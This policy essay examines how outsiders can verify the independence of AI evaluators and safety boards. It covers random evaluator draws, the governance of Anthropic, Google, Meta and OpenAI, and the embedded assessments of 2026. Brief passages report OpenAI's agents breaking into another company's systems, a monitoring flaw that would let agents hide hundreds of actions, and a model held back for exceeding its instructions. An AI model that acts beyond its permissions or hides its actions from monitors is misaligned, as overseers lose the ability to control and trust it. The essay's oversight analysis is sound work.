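Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them, or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. CSIS is mainly describing companies that use AI, but an insurer would also know much less than a developer about an unreleased model.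 Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to explore excluding liabilities from business use of AI.

Developers could also shop for an insurer that asked few questions. A compulsory scheme would need a minimum level of cover and a ban on developers insuring themselves through companies they own. Outsiders would need to see the policy's limit and exclusions, because an insurer has no financial reason to look for a danger that the policy doesn't cover.

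### A lottery that anyone can recompute

J-PAL reports that Gujarat's software assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits a particular plant. But software can contain errors, and someone could tamper with it. Outsiders need two tools from cryptography to check a draw without trusting whoever ran it.

The first is a hash, a string of 64 characters that a standard program computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Cryptographers design hashes so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. An organiser can publish the hash of a secret list and reveal the list later, and anyone can confirm that the list hasn't changed.

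The second tool is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals, such as once a minute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one for years. In another, called drand, several organisations produce each number jointly, so no single member controls it.

Suppose a regulator needs to assign an evaluator to a new model. It could proceed as follows:

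1. On 1 February, it publishes the eligibility rules, the fee, the contract and the level of access to the model. Organisations accept these terms when they apply.
2. On 1 March, it publishes a numbered list of eligible applicants and its reason for rejecting each of the others. If the names must stay secret, it publishes a hash of the list.
3. In the same notice, it names the beacon, the exact time of the draw (say, noon on 8 March) and the formula it will use.
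4. At noon on 8 March, it attaches the beacon's number to each applicant's number on the list, hashes each combination and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The lowest wins, and the others become reserves in that order.
5. It publishes the beacon's number and the full ranking and reveals any sealed list, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
6. If the winner withdraws, the next reserve takes over. A public log records each refusal, objection and replacement, with its date and reason.

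For example, if four applicants' hashes began with 7c, 1f, e0 and 42, the second applicant would win and the fourth would be the first reserve. In this notation, the letters a to f come after the digit 9. A journalist could confirm the result in a few minutes with free software.

The regulator must fix the list of applicants before anyone knows the random number, and it must commit to a single draw. If it favours five of 20 applicants, one draw has a 25% chance of picking one of them. If it can secretly discard results and draw up to five times, the chance rises to 76%. Every cancelled draw should therefore appear in the log.

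Outsiders could uncover a sealed list if they knew the 40 organisations that might be on it. There are only about a trillion possible lists, and a computer could hash them one by one until it found a match. The regulator can prevent this by adding a long random code to the file before hashing it.

If the names must stay secret even after the draw, the regulator can give each applicant a private code and publish a list containing a separate hash of each applicant's name and code. Every applicant can then confirm that its own hash is on the list, and outsiders can count the hashes and rerun the draw. The hashes don't reveal whether every applicant is a real organisation, so a trusted inspector would have to check that.

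### How to rig a fair draw

A random draw can still produce a biased result, because the organiser can influence who is eligible. Suppose 20 organisations could do the work, ten of them lenient and ten strict. If a rule requiring "experience with frontier developers" excludes six of the strict ones, the chance of drawing a lenient evaluator rises from 50% to 71%. Recomputing the draw won't reveal this, so outsiders should ask who wrote each rule, when, and how many known organisations it excluded. The developer can reasonably set security requirements, but someone else should decide who meets them.

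The organiser can also tamper with the list. It could discard an unwelcome application, but receipts for applicants would expose this. It could also enter a friendly firm several times under different names, which a rule giving organisations with the same owner a single shared entry would prevent. Neither measure would help an organisation that never heard about the lottery, so the organiser should advertise it widely and for long enough to let newcomers apply.

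Terms that strict evaluators won't accept can also bias a draw. Suppose all 20 organisations enter the draw before learning that the contract lets the developer veto publication. If each lenient organisation has a 90% chance of accepting and each strict one a 40% chance, the job will go to a lenient one about 70% of the time. Publishing the contract in advance lets everyone see the clause that put strict organisations off, although it doesn't stop them from staying away. A fund or regulator should therefore write the contract, and the terms should not change after the draw.

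A developer that can't control the draw may still hinder an evaluator it didn't want by giving it less time, slower answers or a weaker version of the model. The published terms should specify the evaluator's access in advance, and the evaluator should report any shortfall.

### When a lottery is worth its costs

A developer choosing in good faith would often pick a better evaluator than a lottery would. A lottery could assign a test for biological risks to an organisation that is excellent at testing cyberattacks but knows little about viruses. Separate draws for each specialty would help, but each would have a smaller pool. Of 40 organisations, perhaps ten can assess biological risks, four of those ten have passed the security checks, and two of those four have no serious tie to the developer. The lottery would then choose between two organisations that probably know each other well.

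Security checks can take longer than the period before a release, so every candidate needs to undergo them before the draw. If the licensing body ran the checks, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, a developer could not use them to remove critics.

Frequently changing evaluators wastes what they have learned about a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. A three-year assignment that the developer can't end early would preserve much of that knowledge. If the next assignment also depended on a random draw, the evaluator would have little reason to please the developer to win renewal.

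A lottery can improve behaviour even in a small pool. If three evaluators each have a one-in-three chance of every assignment, being lenient wins them no extra work. But they may still want jobs, donations or research access from the developer, and a draw can't correct a blind spot that all three share. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the technical example of an AI auditor that runs on the same underlying model as the system it is checking, and so is likely to miss the same faults.

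For now, the most practical use of a lottery is probably to choose a second evaluator. The developer would keep its specialist, and a draw would pick another organisation to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. A separate draw, held only after the specialist had submitted its report, would determine whether that report was checked. If each report had a one-in-five chance of being checked, an evaluator that softened five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. A central fund should pay for this work, because otherwise the developer could decide how much checking to buy.

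## Checking deployment committees and safety boards inside companies

A company could assign its evaluators by lottery, but a lottery makes little sense for its board, because the people who approve releases need to learn how the business works and usually serve for years. They also help decide whether to release, while evaluators only report findings to the developer. Members who are directors owe legal duties to the organisation they serve, so asking who could replace a member who voted against a release is more useful than asking whether directors are independent of it.

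Statistical tests are almost no help with these bodies, because a committee with five seats may fill only one a year and companies rarely publish its votes. But outsiders often have better documents about these bodies than about evaluators, because company, charity and securities laws require organisations to record who has power over whom.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is a separate legal body whose Class T shares have no economic value but let it elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It also doesn't vote on releases. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the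 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made those decisions and told the board and the trust before going ahead. The trust comes across as a good governance body but not an AI safety body in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Anthropic wrote at the time that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When it announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, it said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". That could mean anything from notifying the company to giving it an effective veto, so an outsider should ask whether the company has ever objected to a candidate and what happened next.

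Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and one of the original five trustees, chairs the trust. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined later that year. In October, Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic says Bernanke will also contribute to its economic research, so he will be working with staff at the company he helps to oversee.

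Anthropic says that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its share prospectus more cautiously describes a trust "intended to operate as an independent body" of financially disinterested people. Trustees who own no shares may still be paid, so an outsider should check the trust agreement for their fees and who sets them. The agreement should also show who can take a negligent trustee to court. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but this one is a "purpose trust". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that trustees manage such a trust to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people.

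The trust's power also depends on whether it fills its seats. According to Anthropic, the 2026 appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats on the board. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one. Since filling the seat was the trust's job, the vacancy looks more like slowness than a manoeuvre by the company, but the effect on a close vote would have been the same.

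Shareholders may be able to override the trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the new share structure, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not on the trust's directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, in which case the trustees could resist the company's managers only as long as the managers and their staff allowed it.

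Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust appointed both. Outsiders should check whether this committee can stop a release or only advise on one.

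### Google's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published much less about its review bodies. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a danger threshold: the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework didn't commit the company to using any particular one. In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council and that two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

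All three leaders worked for the company, which could presumably reassign them. Senior staff at Google usually receive part of their pay in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's annual statement to shareholders gives the pay of only directors and a few top executives, so it reveals little about what council members earn. Outsiders can't easily rely on evaluators instead, because the company's current framework promises external evaluations only "as appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues note.

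Google was more open in 2019. On 26 March it named eight outsiders to a new council to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her statements on transgender people and immigration. Other critics objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had done any work.

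James's defenders thought that a council on a technology affecting everyone should include conservatives. Her critics suspected that Google wanted to please Republican politicians. Nobody outside Google could settle the argument, because the company had published the members' names but not its selection criteria or the other candidates. Publishing the names did let people object before the council had made any decisions, which is the best time to object to a body meant to last for years. But public protest can also bias selection, because a company that has been through a dispute like this may choose uncontroversial people, who may be reluctant to object to anything themselves.

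### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given up more control over a body that judges its decisions than any AI developer has. Members of its Oversight Board, which rules on appeals about particular posts, contract with the irrevocable trust described earlier, and nobody can end a contract without the trustees' consent. Under the board's charter, trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions.

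Meta still had a strong influence at the start. It appointed the first trustees and picked four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other founding members. Even so, the board overturned Meta's choice in four of its first five decisions, which it published with reasons in January 2021. Outsiders can count these rulings and read the arguments, which they can't do for any of the AI committees.

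Meta still funds the Oversight Board. It added $150 million in 2022 but could let the money run out. Meta also decides which questions the board can settle, since the board's rulings on individual posts are binding but its policy advice is not. In January 2025 Meta loosened its content rules and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

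An AI developer could copy the clause on removal almost word for word, but it would have a much stronger motive than Meta to evade it. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while blocking a new model could cost a developer billions of dollars.

### Documents and questions

Anyone can order the certificate of incorporation of a Delaware company, such as Anthropic, from the state for a small fee. The certificate sets out the share classes and which directors each class elects, but it can leave out agreements among shareholders. Anthropic's trust agreement was still secret when loops described the company's structure on 7 October, but the company published it with its share prospectus less than three weeks later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including the bylaws, the terms of directors' pay, and the trust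 and founder agreements. Two others let Dario Amodei vote shares that two charities own, an arrangement that nobody could have learned about from the certificate.

A prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over materially false statements in it. For the same reason, lawyers choose its words carefully, so phrases such as "intended to" deserve attention.

Anyone who buys Anthropic's shares in the public offering will also be able to inspect certain company records under Delaware law, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since 2025 these records have expressly included board committee minutes and directors' independence questionnaires. The stockholder must explain why each record is relevant, and the company can insist on confidentiality. This right would probably not extend to the trust's own files, because the trust is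 a separate body.

The table lists the questions to ask about any committee and the most useful places to look for answers.

| Subject | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chose each member, and does the company have a say? | Charter, trust agreement, appointment announcements |
| Removal | Who can end a member's term or decline to renew it? | Bylaws, certificate of incorporation, trust agreement |
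| Pay | How much do members get, and who sets the amount? | Charity tax returns, securities filings |
| Equity | Do members own shares in the company, its rivals or its evaluators? | Securities filings, independence questionnaires |
| Information | What must the company show them, and can they speak to staff and evaluators alone? | Safety framework, agreements with attorneys general |
| Record of saying no | How often have they stopped, delayed or changed a release? | Minutes, published decisions |

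The public documents contain almost no information about candidates who were not selected, or why. A charter can show that the directors elected someone unanimously, but not that an executive had quietly discouraged a stricter candidate from standing.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The checklist works best on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because it has an express power to stop releases and two state governments have examined it. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee it as a charity. The commitments let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model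 meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The Foundation's directors elect new directors and decide who sits on the committee, so on paper neither Altman alone nor the investors can appoint a member. But Altman has been one of those directors, so an outsider should ask whether he takes part in these votes.

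In November 2025 the committee had four members. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

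Christiano's career shows how small this field is. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was one of the first trustees at Anthropic and then joined the US government's AI testing centre, where he is still an adviser. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He has long warned that AI could be catastrophic, so he would be a strange choice for a company that wanted a lenient committee. But the announcement doesn't list who else the Foundation considered, and he is the committee's most reassuring member, so his record is a poor basis for judging the whole committee.

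The Foundation's board can also replace members, and no public rule like Meta's prevents it from removing someone because of a decision. Kolter has some informal protection that his colleagues lack. According to Fortune (2025), he and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are the only people named in OpenAI's agreement with the state, so removing him would attract attention. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sat on the for-profit company's board in 2025, so they could approve a business plan and then have to decide whether to block the product it depended on.

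The Foundation's tax returns must list what it pays its directors, but the returns come out late, and the one covering Christiano's first months may not appear until November 2027. Pay from the for-profit company for sitting on its board could matter more, and an outsider should check that the return includes it.

The public record is weakest on equity. Before the restructuring, OpenAI said that its independent directors owned none of its equity, but that doesn't cover their other business interests. D'Angelo's company sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, one of the outside testers that OpenAI credited in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra. If he still owns part of Gray Swan, the head of the committee has a stake in a firm whose work the committee may have to judge, and OpenAI's managers can send that firm business. This is weak evidence of bias,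 because the same expertise would qualify someone to found such a firm and to chair such a committee. But the tie does call for a public statement on what he owns and when he steps aside.

The committee has good formal access to information. Kolter can attend every meeting of the for-profit board and see what it learns about safety decisions, and Christiano is a non-voting observer there too. In practice, the members depend on what staff bring them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, does the first review, weighing the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommending safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can reject its advice. The framework does not name the members. The committee can look into a decision and the board can reverse it, but someone first has to alert them to a possible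 problem.

It is unclear how often that happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes decisions that "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but does not promise that every major release will go to both. Staff may also have become more careful about what they raise. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to both bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. This is one side of a dispute, but the committee could test the claim by interviewing staff without managers present. The result would also matter to outside evaluators, since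 Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved findings to go to this committee.

The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever halted or changed a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

### Committees that never say no

A public record with no blocked releases can't show whether a committee is captured, meaning that it serves the people it should be checking. Critics often treat such a committee as captured. Its defenders reply that staff fix problems before a vote, and that engineers who expect a strict review don't submit a model that would fail it.

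How much that record proves depends on how often a good committee would publicly block a release. Suppose a good committee would publicly block 5% of releases and a captured one would block none. Someone who initially thought capture was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 63% after ten releases without a block, and to 93% after 50. But if a good committee settles most problems privately and publicly blocks only 1% of releases, the estimates rise only to 53% and 62%. A short clean record is therefore very weak evidence of capture and equally weak evidence of independence, so a company shouldn't cite it as proof that its safeguards work.

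OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its instructions (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). This counts against the idea that nobody at OpenAI can say no. But Jain's explanation, as CBS reported it, didn't mention the committee. Staff may have stopped the model before it reached the committee, as the defenders would predict. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions. We would learn more about the committee if it had stopped a model that the executives wanted to release.

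Critics also called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, a rubber stamp because it rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 government requests between 1979 and 2012. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that these figures left out requests that the government had changed under pressure from the court. The court's staff began counting them and found that, over three months, 24.4% of requests changed substantively after the court raised questions. A 2015 law requires yearly figures on how many requests the court grants, modifies and denies.

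AI developers could publish the same kind of count without revealing anything confidential. It would show how many releases the committee considered, and how many it approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused. A captured committee could inflate the number approved with conditions by attaching trivial ones, so someone independent should read a sample of the minutes and check whether any condition required the company to spend time or money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are well placed to do this for OpenAI because they already supervise the charity to which the committee belongs.

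## A worked check of the embedded assessments of 2026

A deployment committee gets most of its information from the company's own staff. Embedded assessments could give it a second source, because they give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that government inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, banks and meat-packing plants. Governments send those inspectors, but Anthropic and OpenAI picked the organisations they let in during 2026. Anyone can check part of that choice using public documents.

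### Pilots and pledges

In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it discloses. METR also spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. This work went deeper than the pilot study, and Charnock and colleagues count it as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

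Most evaluators still worked from outside. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

METR and Redwood Research then carried out two separate projects at OpenAI. One was a pilot review of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI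 said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The other was the six-day investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI granted the six days in stages, first allowing the investigators two days on site and later inviting them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

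On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. In it he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, regardless of what other companies did. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

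Later that month, in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers Altman's own promise much stronger, but OpenAI later presented its assessments as support for its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

### Anthropic's three evaluators

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

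Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected a top company to contribute to their proposed fund. A shortage of money therefore can't be delaying a pool.

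A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said that Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

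Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. METR seems to have bargained for some of these terms. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR could hold out for better terms, but an evaluator that needed the contract might have accepted the earlier ones, and nobody outside would have known that better ones were available.

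METR soon used its right to publish. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders rarely have such direct evidence that an evaluator can disagree with its host in public, even though Anthropic heavily redacted the companion assessment.

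### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. Its four assessors all work on alignment and safeguards, but each has a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
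| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. It has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, and intends to give Transluce wider access for about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he sees as an embedded evaluator's main job.

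Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company approves individual team members in many cases and decides which OpenAI staff they may speak to. Approving people for security reasons is normal, but it lets the company select individuals after it has chosen the organisation. A developer could accept a strict evaluator while turning away its strictest employee. Outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

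The limits on interviews matter even more. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

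A biased choice of interviewees can hide a problem just as a biased choice of evaluators can. Suppose 100 employees work on safety, ten of them know about a serious problem, and Apollo interviews 15. If Apollo picked the 15 at random from all 100, it would have an 82% chance of including at least one of the ten. If it picked at random from an approved list that left out eight of the ten but nobody else, the chance would fall to 30%. The managers who drew up the list might not know about the problem, and might simply have approved the people they trusted most.

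Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This is a useful protection, and a count of refused interviews would strengthen it.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni after Altman's promise and before the November agreements. The company cites the handling of sensitive information, while two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. These accounts may be compatible, because Mowshowitz says the alleged sharing of information took place during an outside collaboration on safety.

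Balesni wrote that during Balesni's last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. When Balesni asked colleagues why, given what Altman had promised, nobody had a good answer. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from that promise. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the incident investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

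Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company can fairly dismiss someone who shares trade secrets carelessly, but a company that wanted to discourage candour could give the same reason. The timing doesn't settle this either, since people who work closely with evaluators have more chances to break the rules on sharing information. An independent lawyer who could read the messages and the agreements with the evaluators could probably resolve much of the doubt.

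Whoever is right, OpenAI's employees now have a reason to be careful around assessors. An unapproved employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo also knows that OpenAI will find out early in the conversation. If Apollo's reports mention no complaints from staff, that is therefore only weak evidence that staff had none.

### Six questions about the choice

The table applies the check's main questions to both companies. An answer is "shown" if outsiders can confirm it from published agreements, announcements by both sides or later conduct. It is "asserted" if it rests on the word of one party or on a news report, and "unknown" if the public statements don't settle it.

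| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the selection procedure public? | Unknown, beyond general criteria | Unknown |
| Are the candidates known? | Shown for the three evaluators; asserted for Hugging Face; unknown for the rest | Shown for the four assessors; unknown for the rest |
| Who pays? | Asserted that Anthropic pays Accenture and METR pays its own way; unknown for SecureBio | Asserted that METR takes no company money; unknown for the other three |
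| What other business do they have? | Shown for Accenture's commercial partnership; unknown for the rest | Asserted that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire; unknown for the rest |
| Who may publish? | Shown for METR; asserted that the others have narrower rights | Asserted that all four may publish something |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic has at least published criteria. It says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can test an appointed evaluator against these criteria, but many organisations would meet them, so the criteria don't explain why Anthropic chose these three.

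Naming Hugging Face before reaching an agreement was a small but useful step, because outsiders will know whom to ask about the terms if the talks fail.

Apollo generally charges for its work, so OpenAI is probably paying it, but how much Apollo depends on the fee matters more than the fee itself.

The right to end an assessment can be as powerful as the right to choose the evaluator. A developer that can stop an assessment at a week's notice doesn't need to veto the report, because it can make sure that the evaluator never finishes it. The planned lengths of OpenAI's assessments don't show whether OpenAI can end them early, since a four-month contract may still allow either side to leave after one month.

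### Accenture and the bar on other business

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The letter states that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to promote its Claude models to companies, along with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this conflict.

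Accenture's business with Anthropic looks like a clear breach of the letter's condition, even if Faculty's engineers never think about sales. Accenture described Anthropic as a select strategic partner, and it now has a large group of staff whose work depends on companies wanting to buy Claude. A damaging report on Claude's safety could hurt that group. The letter doesn't define "significant", and the income from Anthropic might be a small share of Accenture's total, so Accenture could reply that the business is not significant to a firm of its size. But the partnership and the number of staff who depend on it suggest otherwise.

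The bias might favour AI companies in general rather than Anthropic alone. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Accenture goes on to evaluate both companies, it will have little reason to prefer one to the other, but it will profit when businesses trust AI. Comparing its findings on the two companies would not reveal leniency towards both. A better test would be to have METR repeat some of Accenture's work on the same model.

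METR appears to meet the condition, since it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If those ties affected its findings, we would expect METR to be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. It attacked the monitoring systems of both companies in 2026 and found vulnerabilities in both. One assessment of each is too few to rule out a difference in treatment, but anyone who suspects bias can repeat the comparison as more reports appear.

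Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If OpenAI pays for the assessment as a service, the letter's bar on other business might apply. If not, an approach that Goodfire turned down is fairly weak evidence that it depends on OpenAI, and may even suggest that it is independent.

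### Several evaluators with differing views

The letter also calls for several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, working across a range of important risks. OpenAI has four organisations and Anthropic has three, so both meet the requirement for several, which is the easy part of this condition.

Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of risks. SecureBio reviews chemical and biological dangers, METR studies how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Accenture tests models and safeguards. Accenture has the most distinctive outlook of the three because it comes from business consulting, not the small community that worries about catastrophic risk. It may therefore do the most to prevent a monoculture, but it also has the most serious conflict of interest because it sells Claude. Anthropic could get the same benefit from an insurer, an engineering-safety firm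 or a university group that doesn't sell Claude.

OpenAI's assessors all focus on the behaviour and oversight of its models during training and internal use. OpenAI calls this an initial phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, plans to work with "multiple independent third parties" with diverse approaches. So far it has announced nobody in this programme to examine everyday harms, such as those to children or people in distress. It may have sensibly chosen to start with the risks that had just caused an incident.

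Having several evaluators also helps less if each works alone on a different question. According to the letter, evaluators should be free to reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Apollo and METR will both look for signs of misbehaviour in training, so OpenAI could let them examine the same run and publish any disagreement. This would give outsiders a rare direct comparison between two evaluators with the same access.

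### How the other terms compare

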